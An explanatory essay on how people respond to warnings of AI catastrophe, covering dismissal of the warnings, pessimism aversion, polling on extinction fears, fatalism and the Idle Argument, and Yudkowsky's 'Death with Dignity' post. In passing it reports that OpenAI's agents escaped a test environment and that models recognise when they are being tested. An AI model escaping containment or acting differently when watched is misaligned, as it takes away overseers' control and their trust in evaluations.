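Politicians reacted within days. The Next Web reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". Michael thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harms. This offered an alternative view, although "doom loop" is only a label. Sacks wanted Anthropic's stock market listing paused until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. A year earlier, he had attributed the company's warnings to fear-mongering.

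The most substantial criticism came from Gary Marcus, a researcher who has long argued that the industry exaggerates what AI can do. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against false claims about his career and an unsupported story that he was a Democratic operative. He accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think, but argues that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on war or on how the world works. He also says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would go on to kill every last human.

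This is a good objection to the word "all". People live on remote islands and in submarines, and a plan that kills most of humanity could easily miss some of them. The objection is much less reassuring about mass death or a permanent loss of control, which don't require the machine to find everyone. Marcus himself considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks.

Other critics complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to do. Forlini notes that he named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who should resign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing about the companies' practices that wasn't already public. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what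 the race would push it to do later. He could hardly have leaked evidence of misconduct he hadn't seen, but without such evidence, his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly" sounds stronger than what he had to report.

The complaint about action is fairer. Coxon's one request was that researchers at the labs call for different conditions, but almost none of his readers worked at a lab. A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Coxon's posts didn't suggest anything the friend could do.

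Huang responded later that month, telling CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He objected that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions could scare young people out of going to college (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton admits that his figure is a guess, but Huang's zero is a much bolder one because it rules out every route to disaster. Huang also said that the people giving the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but said in the same answer that he didn't know their motives.

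### Marketing and regulatory capture

Critics who dismiss AI warnings usually call them marketing, a bid for regulatory capture, religion or science fiction, or a distraction from something more important.

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, explains the charge that AI warnings are marketing. The reasoning is that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot of money, so a founder can attract investors by playing up the danger. If this were the main reason for the warnings, they should come mostly from people with something to sell, who should sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon fits this explanation poorly, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Hinton left Google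 so that he could speak more freely.

Marcus makes a different charge, which doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. He thinks a decade of doomer talk has made the AI companies richer, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time they hear that AI will kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and made people worry. In 2016, by contrast, ITIF said that warnings would drive investors away. Nobody on either side has separated the effect of the warnings on investment from the effect of the products.

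In the 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that its leaders now seem to believe it. That would explain why they sound sincere. It would also mean that their warnings aren't a marketing trick, so critics would have to show that the belief is false.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written in its own favour, for instance by making them so expensive to follow that small rivals give up. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed for heavy burdens on their competitors, including those who release their models openly. Huang has made two opposing versions of the charge. In January he suggested that the warnings were meant to produce regulations that would "suffocate startups", but in September he said that the companies were "actually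 not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from existing ones.

Either might be true of a particular bill, depending on what it says. SB-1047, a Californian proposal whose backers Ng criticises, would mainly have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. Its opponents replied that start-ups build on large models that others release for free, and that the bill might have made companies stop releasing them. People can usefully debate the bill's effects without deciding whether anyone is lying about extinction.

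A danger can also be real when the person warning about it stands to gain. An airline might lobby for strict inspections because they would bankrupt a smaller rival, but the planes would still need inspecting. Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his business has the same reason to discount Huang's reassurance, since a slowdown in AI would hurt chip sales. Ng comes close to this view, writing that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

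### Religion and science fiction

Huang, Ng and ITIF have all compared AI warnings to science fiction. The comparison proves little by itself, since submarines and trips to the Moon also appeared in fiction first. But it can be shorthand for a serious objection, that the predicted scenario includes steps for which nobody has any evidence.

There is now evidence for some of those steps. Coxon told Axios that models which know they are being tested used to be science fiction and are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The escape of OpenAI's agents is further evidence. Neither comes close to showing that an AI would want to kill everyone or could do it. A critic who uses the phrase "science fiction" today should say which step is fictional, as Marcus does in objecting to the last one.

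The comparison with religion is easier to test, because it implies that believers hold their view whatever the evidence. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton had thought that general AI was decades away but shortened his estimate in 2023. Christiano said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of losing control very soon. Some people who expect doom may well be beyond persuasion, but these two changed their views in response to what AI systems could do, and both had technical reasons.

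### Distraction

People who call AI warnings a distraction disagree about what the warnings distract from. ITIF said they distract from the benefits of AI. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry 2026), Huang also used the word in September 2026. More often, critics say the warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that people should focus on those harms rather than on "end-of-humanity hype".

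Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments, run from February to June 2024 with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Three groups each read five news items, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items differed in content but not in tone. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

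The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

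One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four will usually pass the standard 5% threshold by chance. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

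So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about biased algorithms, at least in the few minutes after they read five headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect. Institutions might also neglect present harms even if individuals don't, which ratings would not show. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made present harms less visible, but it treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

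To settle whether work on extinction takes money from work on present harms, somebody would have to trace whether the funding would otherwise have gone to present harms or to something unrelated. Some measures would also address both. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious failures would cover a biased hiring system as well as an escaped agent.

### How common dismissal is

The examples above cannot show that dismissal is the rule, because anyone who looks for dismissals will find some. Polls give a broader picture of public opinion. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to a comparison of surveys by Our World in Data. The question prompted people to consider the subject, so the figure doesn't show how often they otherwise think about it. In March 2026, the Centre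 for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with the remark that people had moved on and begun using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. People can worry about something and rarely talk about it, so the remark and the poll are compatible. But if the public had dismissed the warnings, the poll would not have found so much concern.

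Some members of Congress have also taken the warnings seriously. The Next Web's account of the response to Coxon mentions the FRONTIER Act, which would create oversight of advanced models and has bipartisan support, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until safety rules exist. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. But by early December 2026, Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI. Hong reports that President Trump had rejected calls for more regulation on the grounds that existing criminal and civil law was enough.

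Dismissal is therefore common among some of the people with the most power over AI in the United States, but it is not the general response and has probably become less common since 2016. A bigger obstacle may be people who accept the warning and keep building AI anyway. Amodei said that he mostly agreed with Coxon and then, by paddo's account, published a plan to keep building. Marks explains that developers do this because they have commercial reasons to continue and believe that less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology.

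## Pessimism aversion: refusing to look at bad possibilities

A few years after he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Mustafa Suleyman spoke to about a dozen of the technology industry's most influential founders and executives. He told them that AI might invade people's privacy, spread misinformation, produce new cyberweapons and, over the next few decades, replace much office work. His last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* showing townspeople charging with clubs and torches. "The pitchforks are coming," he said. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar describe blank stares followed by objections. The executives asked why economic data showed no sign of these effects. They said that AI would create new demand and therefore new jobs, and that people had always found solutions.

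Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, Suleyman attended a university seminar on the risks of technology. A professor explained that machines for making DNA now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, fit on a bench in a garage, and could soon let someone create a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature. The professor thought that a single person probably already had "the capacity to kill a billion people". People in the audience squirmed and said that surely somebody could lock down the databases or secure the hardware. That evening they all went out for pizza and chatted as usual, including Suleyman, although the talk bothered him for months.

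He calls this reaction the pessimism-aversion trap and defines it as the misguided analysis that results when "a fear of confronting potentially dark realities" overwhelms someone, together with the tendency to look away. The book's glossary leaves out the fear and defines pessimism aversion as a tendency to "ignore, downplay, or reject" accounts that seem too negative. This definition is much broader, because it could include someone who rejects a gloomy forecast after studying it carefully and finding a mistake.

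The boardroom story is weak evidence of fear, because the executives gave arguments and the question about economic data was fair. The seminar is more convincing, because the audience assumed that safeguards must exist without naming any. The dinner proves little, because people who believed the professor would still have eaten dinner.

Suleyman thinks almost everyone has some version of this reaction, but that it tends to come from people in secure and powerful positions, who struggle to accept any real challenge to their world order. Many of them agree with criticisms of technology and "nod along" without doing anything. He may be right that the reaction is more common among such people, but his two stories can't show it, because both audiences were secure and powerful and he had no group of less powerful people to compare them with. The executives also made their money from technology,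 so they might have discounted his warning because acting on it would be expensive, not because they were afraid to think about it.

Suleyman admits that facing the danger has risks too. People who stop looking away, he writes, may become so crippled by fear and outrage that "everything feels futile". So some people may look away to protect themselves from despair, a response that fear researchers call defensive avoidance. Simply forcing them to look could turn their denial into fatalism. He tries to avoid this by following his warning with ten steps for containing the technology.

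### Optimism bias and apocalypse blindness

Suleyman calls pessimism aversion a variant of optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked American students to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely than their classmates to get divorced or have an early heart attack. Some of them were surely right, but students can't on average be at lower risk than their classmates, so the group as a whole was too optimistic.

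Weinstein's method can reveal a bias without guessing at people's motives. Polls about AI and jobs hint at a similar pattern. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. That September, Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. But the majority in each poll could be right. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, most workers would still have been correct to feel safe. Comparing personal risk with overall risk doesn't work for extinction, because everyone would die.

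In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders described people's "apocalypse blindness" in the face of nuclear weapons. He argued that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine or feel. Someone can mourn one death, but can't feel a hundred thousand times as much grief for a hundred thousand deaths. This explanation doesn't require people to be optimistic, though Anders also blamed faith in progress, which he thought makes it hard to conceive of an end.

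The patient with the hospital letter shows how these ideas differ. If she has an optimism bias, she reads that half of people with her illness die and assumes she will survive. If she is averse to pessimism, she leaves the letter unopened. If she has the blindness Anders described, she reads the letter, believes it, feels nothing and goes to work. A vivid description of the illness might help in the last case, but it could make the averse patient less willing to look. The cheerful dinner after the seminar fits Anders's account at least as well as Suleyman's, since a billion deaths may have been too many for anyone at the table to feel.

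### Voters who expect extinction and rank it low

Many voters seem to acknowledge the danger of AI without treating it as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the magazine's June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

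These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two issues. Roughly one in 14 voters who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about one in 18 other voters. These fractions are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity seem to have been only slightly more likely to treat it as a top issue.

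Aversion is one possible explanation, but a ranking has room for only two issues, and voters have other urgent problems. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day in November, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. A parent who can't afford groceries may rank prices first without being afraid to think about AI.

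Far more people name AI as an important issue when they can choose several. In an October poll by AP-NORC, 35% of adults put AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Part of the gap between 6% and 35% may be due to the different sample or to the publicity around Coxon's resignation in September, but the question format probably matters a good deal. The Argument's *The NYT is wrong* made a similar point about health care. It disputed a claim that voters no longer cared much about health care, because the claim rested on polls asking for a single most important issue, while the magazine had asked for two.

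AI is also a new political issue. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance but found that it had risen more than any other over the previous year. People may need time to connect a new danger with how they vote.

Some of the 27% may not hold the belief firmly. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog SmarterArticles, reported that 53% of Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The questions and samples differed, but such a wide range suggests that many people are making up an answer on the spot. The Argument's summary also gives no timeframe, and a voter who expects extinction in 300 years has little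 reason to make it an issue in the next election.

The magazine's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Their poll found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls gave little idea of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. This explanation is close to Anders's, and it is worrying because, as Yank-Jacobs says, it may take a crisis to change people's priorities.

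Others may leave AI out of a ranking because they don't think voting will help. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found suspicion and fatalism about AI among Americans aged 18 to 34. When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% said neither, the most common answer. People who have given up on both parties might leave AI out even if they think about it every day.

The voters in The Argument's poll were willing to say that humanity would probably die out, so they don't seem to be avoiding the subject. Americans also support doing something about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favoured independent safety standards, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

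Politics also matters. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If people's answers mainly reflected an ingrained gut reaction, it would be hard to explain why only liberals became more worried.

The poll shows that many people hold an alarming belief without giving it much political priority, but it is poor evidence that fear is the reason. Researchers could test this more directly by letting people choose what to read and seeing whether they avoid bleak reports about AI more than cheerful ones of the same quality.

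### Telling fear from doubt

The main objection to the idea of pessimism aversion is that it lets someone giving a warning explain away any disagreement. They can say that listeners who argue are afraid of the truth, and that those who agree but carry on as before are just nodding along. Suleyman comes close to doing this. He lists several objections to his view, including that change will be gradual and that history is full of doomsayers who were wrong, and then immediately describes pessimism aversion as "an emotional response". He argues his case over the next several hundred pages, but he suggests why people might disagree with him before arguing that they are mistaken.

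A critic could diagnose Suleyman in the same way, by saying that he enjoys being the only person in the room who sees the danger. Neither diagnosis helps us decide whether a garage laboratory could produce a pandemic. Suleyman's definition of pessimism aversion also includes the word "misguided", so someone warning of a danger has to show that the listener's analysis is wrong before using the term.

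Even a correct diagnosis says nothing about the size of the risk. Suppose a town gets a warning that has a 10% chance of being true, and an engineer rejects it. From experience, the town knows that she rejects 90% of false warnings but only 30% of true ones. Her rejection should lower the town's estimate to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%.

Now suppose she rejects every frightening warning without reading it. Her rejection would be equally likely whether the warning was true or false, so the estimate should stay at 10%. Learning that she does this removes a reason for reassurance, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate above 10%.

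The warner can find out which kind of listener she is by asking which step in the argument she thinks fails. At the seminar, "surely the databases could be locked down" was only a hope. A sceptic might have said that many companies check DNA orders against lists of dangerous sequences. The professor could have replied that someone with a DNA synthesiser in a garage doesn't need to place an order, and they would have had something to investigate. Marcus passes this test when he objects that nobody has explained how an AI would kill every human.

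The warner can also ask the sceptic what would change her mind. Suleyman gave a good answer in 2023, when he was the sceptic. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the obsession with superintelligence had been a distraction. He thought the image of a model that breaks out and deceives its makers was the wrong metaphor, although he did see some risk of an existential threat within about a decade. Someone who feared such a breakout could have accused him of pessimism aversion, because he was a powerful executive rejecting a bleak story while his company built one of the world's largest supercomputers.

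But Suleyman gave reasons, and he named two developments that should give people pause: AI that acts without human oversight and AI that improves itself. He also said of his warnings, "If I'm wrong, rip it apart and let's debate it." Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment. People who still hold his 2023 view should be able to say why the escape doesn't change it. If they add new conditions whenever the old ones are met, their doubts start to look less reasoned.

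Another sign of pessimism aversion is demanding more evidence for bad news than for good. For example, someone might accept a graph of AI progress as evidence that AI will soon cure cancer, but call the same graph speculation when it appears in a warning. Huang seems to have applied this double standard when he called Hinton's 10% unscientific but offered an equally ungrounded 0%. That doesn't show he is afraid, though, because his interest in selling chips would have the same effect.

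When people agree with a warning and do nothing, their inaction should be judged by what they could have done. Forlini's friend, the arts reporter, had no obvious way to reduce the risk from AI, so her inaction reveals very little about her state of mind. An executive who puts the risk at 10% and could pay for more safety testing has fewer excuses. He may still have a reason, such as believing that the tests don't work, but he should be able to give it.

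## Fatalism: why a likely disaster is not an inevitable one

Fatalism excuses everyone from acting, both the executive who could pay for safety tests and the arts reporter who can't, because it implies that nothing they do would make a difference. In everyday speech the word often means an attitude of resignation. Philosophers usually mean the view that people are powerless to do anything except what they actually do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes the view closest to the one at issue here, that events will turn out the same whatever anyone does, and calls it "barely coherent" on the face of it. It is hard to take seriously as a claim about all events, since people who walk in front of trains die more often than people who wait. But it can be true of a particular outcome. Nobody can stop the Sun from burning out, and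 a fatalist thinks nobody can stop an AI catastrophe either.

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A patient with a tumour could believe this and still have the operation, because the past may bring about her recovery through the operation. Despair is a loss of hope, but a despairing patient may still go to surgery if her daughter drives her there. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, the philosopher van der Lugt argues that people facing climate change should avoid fatalism but need not avoid pessimism. According to a review in Inside Story, her pessimist expects a bad outcome but hopes it won't happen.

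### The Idle Argument

The best-known argument for doing nothing is more than two thousand years old. Greek philosophers called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who obeyed it would never act at all. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, which Logic Museum prints in Latin and English:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
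3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed in fate but denied that every fated outcome will happen whatever people do. He said that some outcomes are fated together with the acts that lead to them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that Oedipus will be born whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. Likewise, the patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover.

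Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus’ Reply to the Idle Argument?*, discusses another of Chrysippus’ examples. Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave a match without taking a single blow. It would be absurd to conclude that he can fight with his hands down, because the prediction was based on how well he guards himself. An optimistic forecast about AI may likewise assume that people will take precautions, and if so, it is no reason to skip them.

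Chrysippus did think that some outcomes come about whatever a person does, such as Socrates dying on a certain day. Ferreira reports David Sedley's suggestion that several routes led to the same date, so that if Socrates had escaped from prison, he might have fallen ill and died that day anyway. Susanne Bobzien objects that the idle patient could then defend her idleness by saying that her own death may be fated in the same way. Chrysippus's reply therefore proves only that an outcome can depend on what people do. To find out whether a particular outcome does, someone has to look at its causes.

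Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the following century, objected instead that if earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether the patient calls the doctor, and then nothing is in the patient's power. He concluded that fate can't settle everything, since some things are in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the Idle Argument as a successful objection to the Stoics. These are serious problems for anyone who believes in both fate and freedom, but they don't make the doctor useless, because she could cure the patient whether or not the patient was free to call her.

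Cicero noticed that the argument can be made without the word "fate". It can start from the claim that "You will recover" has always been either true or false. But a true statement about the future doesn't force anything to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone saying in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National. The prediction was true, though nobody thinks the victory was inevitable.

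### The air raid

Londoners used the same reasoning during the Second World War, as Dummett (1964) recalls in *Bringing About the Past*. Some said that a bomb either had your number on it or it didn't. When the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him or it isn't. If it is, his precautions will fail, and if it isn't, they are unnecessary, so he may as well stay at home.

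Dummett finds the mistake in the word "superfluous". Suppose the man is in fact going to survive. The fatalist infers that he will survive even if he stays at home. This follows only if "if" has a very weak meaning, on which "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B doesn't. But if the man goes to the shelter, he doesn't stay at home, so on this meaning two sentences are both true:

- If he stays at home, he will survive.
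- If he stays at home, he will die.

The fatalist needs the first sentence to rule out the second, and it doesn't. The shelter may be exactly what saves him.

Dummett accepts the other half of the argument, that the man's precautions will fail if he is going to die in the raid. But when the siren sounds, nobody knows who will die. Suppose 10 of the 100 people in a street would die if everyone stayed at home, and two if everyone used the shelter. The shelter doesn't help those two, but it saves eight others.

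The argument is no better when it is about AI. Its premise is then that AI will either destroy humanity or not, and its conclusion is that safety work is either futile or superfluous. This would excuse optimists from safety work as easily as it would excuse pessimists.

### From 90% to 89%

Someone who rejects the Idle Argument may still feel that cutting a risk from 90% to 89% is hardly worth the trouble, while cutting it from 2% to 1% sounds like a triumph. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, both save the same number of lives in expectation:

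| Change in risk | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 89% | 7.2 billion | 7.12 billion | 80 million |
| 2% to 1% | 160 million | 80 million | 80 million |

Lowering the risk of disaster from 90% to 89% prevents as many disasters, on average, as lowering it from 2% to 1%. If a hundred planets faced each risk, about 11 would survive instead of 10 in the first case, and about 99 instead of 98 in the second. The second change sounds better because it halves the risk, while the first reduces it by only about a ninetieth.

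The calculation assumes that nothing else is about to kill the people it counts. If AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone, cutting an unrelated extinction risk from 2% to 1% would save only 8 million lives in expectation, because AI would probably kill the people saved from the other risk. This gives a pessimist about AI a reason to care less about other extinction risks, but not about AI. The calculation also doesn't show that both changes are equally easy to achieve.

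### Two kinds of AI fatalism

Some AI fatalists believe that catastrophe is certain. Others believe only that someone will certainly build the technology, and they may be optimistic about the result.

Machdyne's blog post *Superalignment is a Fool's Errand* (2025) comes close to the first belief. It complains that people don't take the risk of AI destroying humanity seriously enough, then says that "there probably isn't anything we can do to significantly reduce the risk". This is a claim about causes, so Chrysippus and Dummett can't refute it by logic alone. But "probably" leaves some chance that a project would help. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the post is right and a 10% chance that some project would lower the risk by one percentage point. On average, the project would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the figure in Gowers's calculation, and save eight million lives. Giving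 up on these grounds makes sense only if a person is extremely sure that nothing will work.

The other belief is usually stated as "if we don't build it, someone else will". It suits anyone who would lose money from a halt. An AI company that holds it can agree that its product may be dangerous and go on selling it. Its investors and chip suppliers still make money, its staff keep their salaries and shares, and politicians avoid a difficult vote. Marks gave a version of this belief as one reason developers who fear AI keep building it. Those developers may well be sincere, and the belief isn't false just because it is profitable.

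Closing any one laboratory may change nothing, because its rivals might well hire the staff and carry on. But that doesn't show that nothing would change if all the laboratories stopped together, just as a thousand commuters leaving their cars at home might clear the roads even though one wouldn't. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted government support for international work on slowing down, which is a way of making companies act together. And even if somebody will build the technology eventually, people can still influence when that happens and what safeguards exist by then.

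Anyone who is certain of catastrophe also has to be certain that somebody will build a dangerous AI. MIRI believes governments could stop everyone from building one. If they could, a catastrophe caused by such an AI wouldn't be inevitable.

### "Death with Dignity"

MIRI has had to explain that it hasn't given up, largely because of a post by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was "unattainable", people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

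Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a score in bits, so that doubling the odds always adds one bit. If p is the probability of survival, the score is

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

At a 1% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 99, and the score is about −6.6. At 2%, the odds are 2 to 98, and the score is about −5.6. A project that raised the chance from 1% to 2% would therefore earn about one bit of dignity.

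The number of bits gained is not proportional to the number of lives saved. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06 bits but saves 80 million lives in expectation, as many as raising it from 1% to 2%. Raising it from 0.001% to 0.002% adds a whole bit but saves only 80,000 lives in expectation.

The scale helps people who disagree about the total risk agree about progress. Christiano, who rejected most of the post's factual claims, liked the scale for this reason. He imagined a research breakthrough that lowered his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Although this would halve Christiano's estimate and barely change Yudkowsky's, it would count as about 1.2 bits of progress for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky, so they would roughly agree on how much it had helped.

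Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage desperate acts. People with very little hope are tempted to reason that if their plan fails, everyone will die anyway, so they may as well assume it will work. He replied that they seldom stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He thought such schemes usually do harm and take resources from work that might help if things turned out unexpectedly well. He also opposed lying for the cause, because it probably wouldn't save anyone and would destroy the trust people would need if a real chance appeared.

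The scoring also discourages gambles. Suppose humanity has a 0.5% chance of survival, and a rash scheme is equally likely to raise it to 1% or cut it to 0.1%. The scheme would raise the average chance slightly, to 0.55%, but its expected score is negative because success would gain about one bit and failure would lose about 2.3. Someone who cared only about survival and trusted these numbers should take the gamble. But desperate people seldom have numbers they can trust, so a rule that makes them too cautious may work better in practice.

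This is not fatalism, because an action earns dignity only if it improves the odds. In the post, Yudkowsky asked himself whether dignity meant giving up a hopeless fight, and answered, "Don't be ridiculous." He thought people who kept working would be better able to use any chance he had not foreseen.

Many readers still understandably took the post as surrender. It called survival unattainable, described doubling the chances as going from "0% to 0%", and mentioned that Yudkowsky was now trying a little less hard. It said that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, which sounds like the belief that somebody is certain to build the technology. The date added to the confusion, and a colleague had to explain that the title and the last answer were jokes, that the rest was sincere, and that MIRI had not given up. He added that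 five MIRI researchers had answered his survey the year before and put the risk at between 66% and 98%.

One reader called the slogan "tantamount to giving up", while another said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment. More than three years later, João (2025) still wrote in *Debugging Despair ~> A bet about Satisfaction and Values* that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat".

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* offers a more sympathetic reading. When people care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it, they often do nothing, even if some actions would help. They can try to change their psychology, their beliefs or their goal. Changing their psychology is hard, and believing something because it is comforting is self-deception. Yudkowsky instead offered a new goal that people could make progress towards.

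### Ladish's reply

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) accepted the strategy but thought the slogan "dying with dignity" would put people off. He pointed out that the phrase usually refers to terminally ill people who choose to end their lives, and it made him think of a patient who is peaceful and has stopped fighting.

He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an "out" is a card or event that could still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose in two turns unless she draws one particular card from the 40 left in her deck. Playing safe might let her survive another turn or two before losing anyway. If she plays to her outs, she knows that she will probably lose, but she arranges everything so that she will win if the card comes.

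Ladish wrote that, for AI, playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. That could include searching for new approaches to alignment, talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time. He admitted that he didn't know of any outs.

Other readers objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who wrongly believes only one way is left may ruin other chances he hasn't noticed. One out may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary careful work would be better than a bold gamble. Ladish agreed that this was a danger but worried more that people would stop looking for good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

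Ladish's slogan is better for people who are close to giving up, and Yudkowsky's warnings are better for those who are close to acting recklessly. People who adopt the card player's attitude toward AI risk can't calculate their odds as she can.

### When to work on something else

Low odds of survival can be a good reason to change plans if they make further effort less effective. Suppose a research team's work always adds 0.1 bits to humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 50%, the work raises it to about 51.7%. If the chance is 1%, the work raises it to only about 1.07%, which saves about a twenty-fourth as many lives in expectation. A percentage point is worth as much at 90% risk as at 2%, but it may be much harder to gain when either disaster or survival is almost certain. Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for having worked hardest when the odds seemed close to even.

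Even at 1%, the team would save more than five million lives in expectation, so it should switch only if it could do more good elsewhere. But a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save only eight lives in expectation, so someone who could save nine in another way should do that instead.

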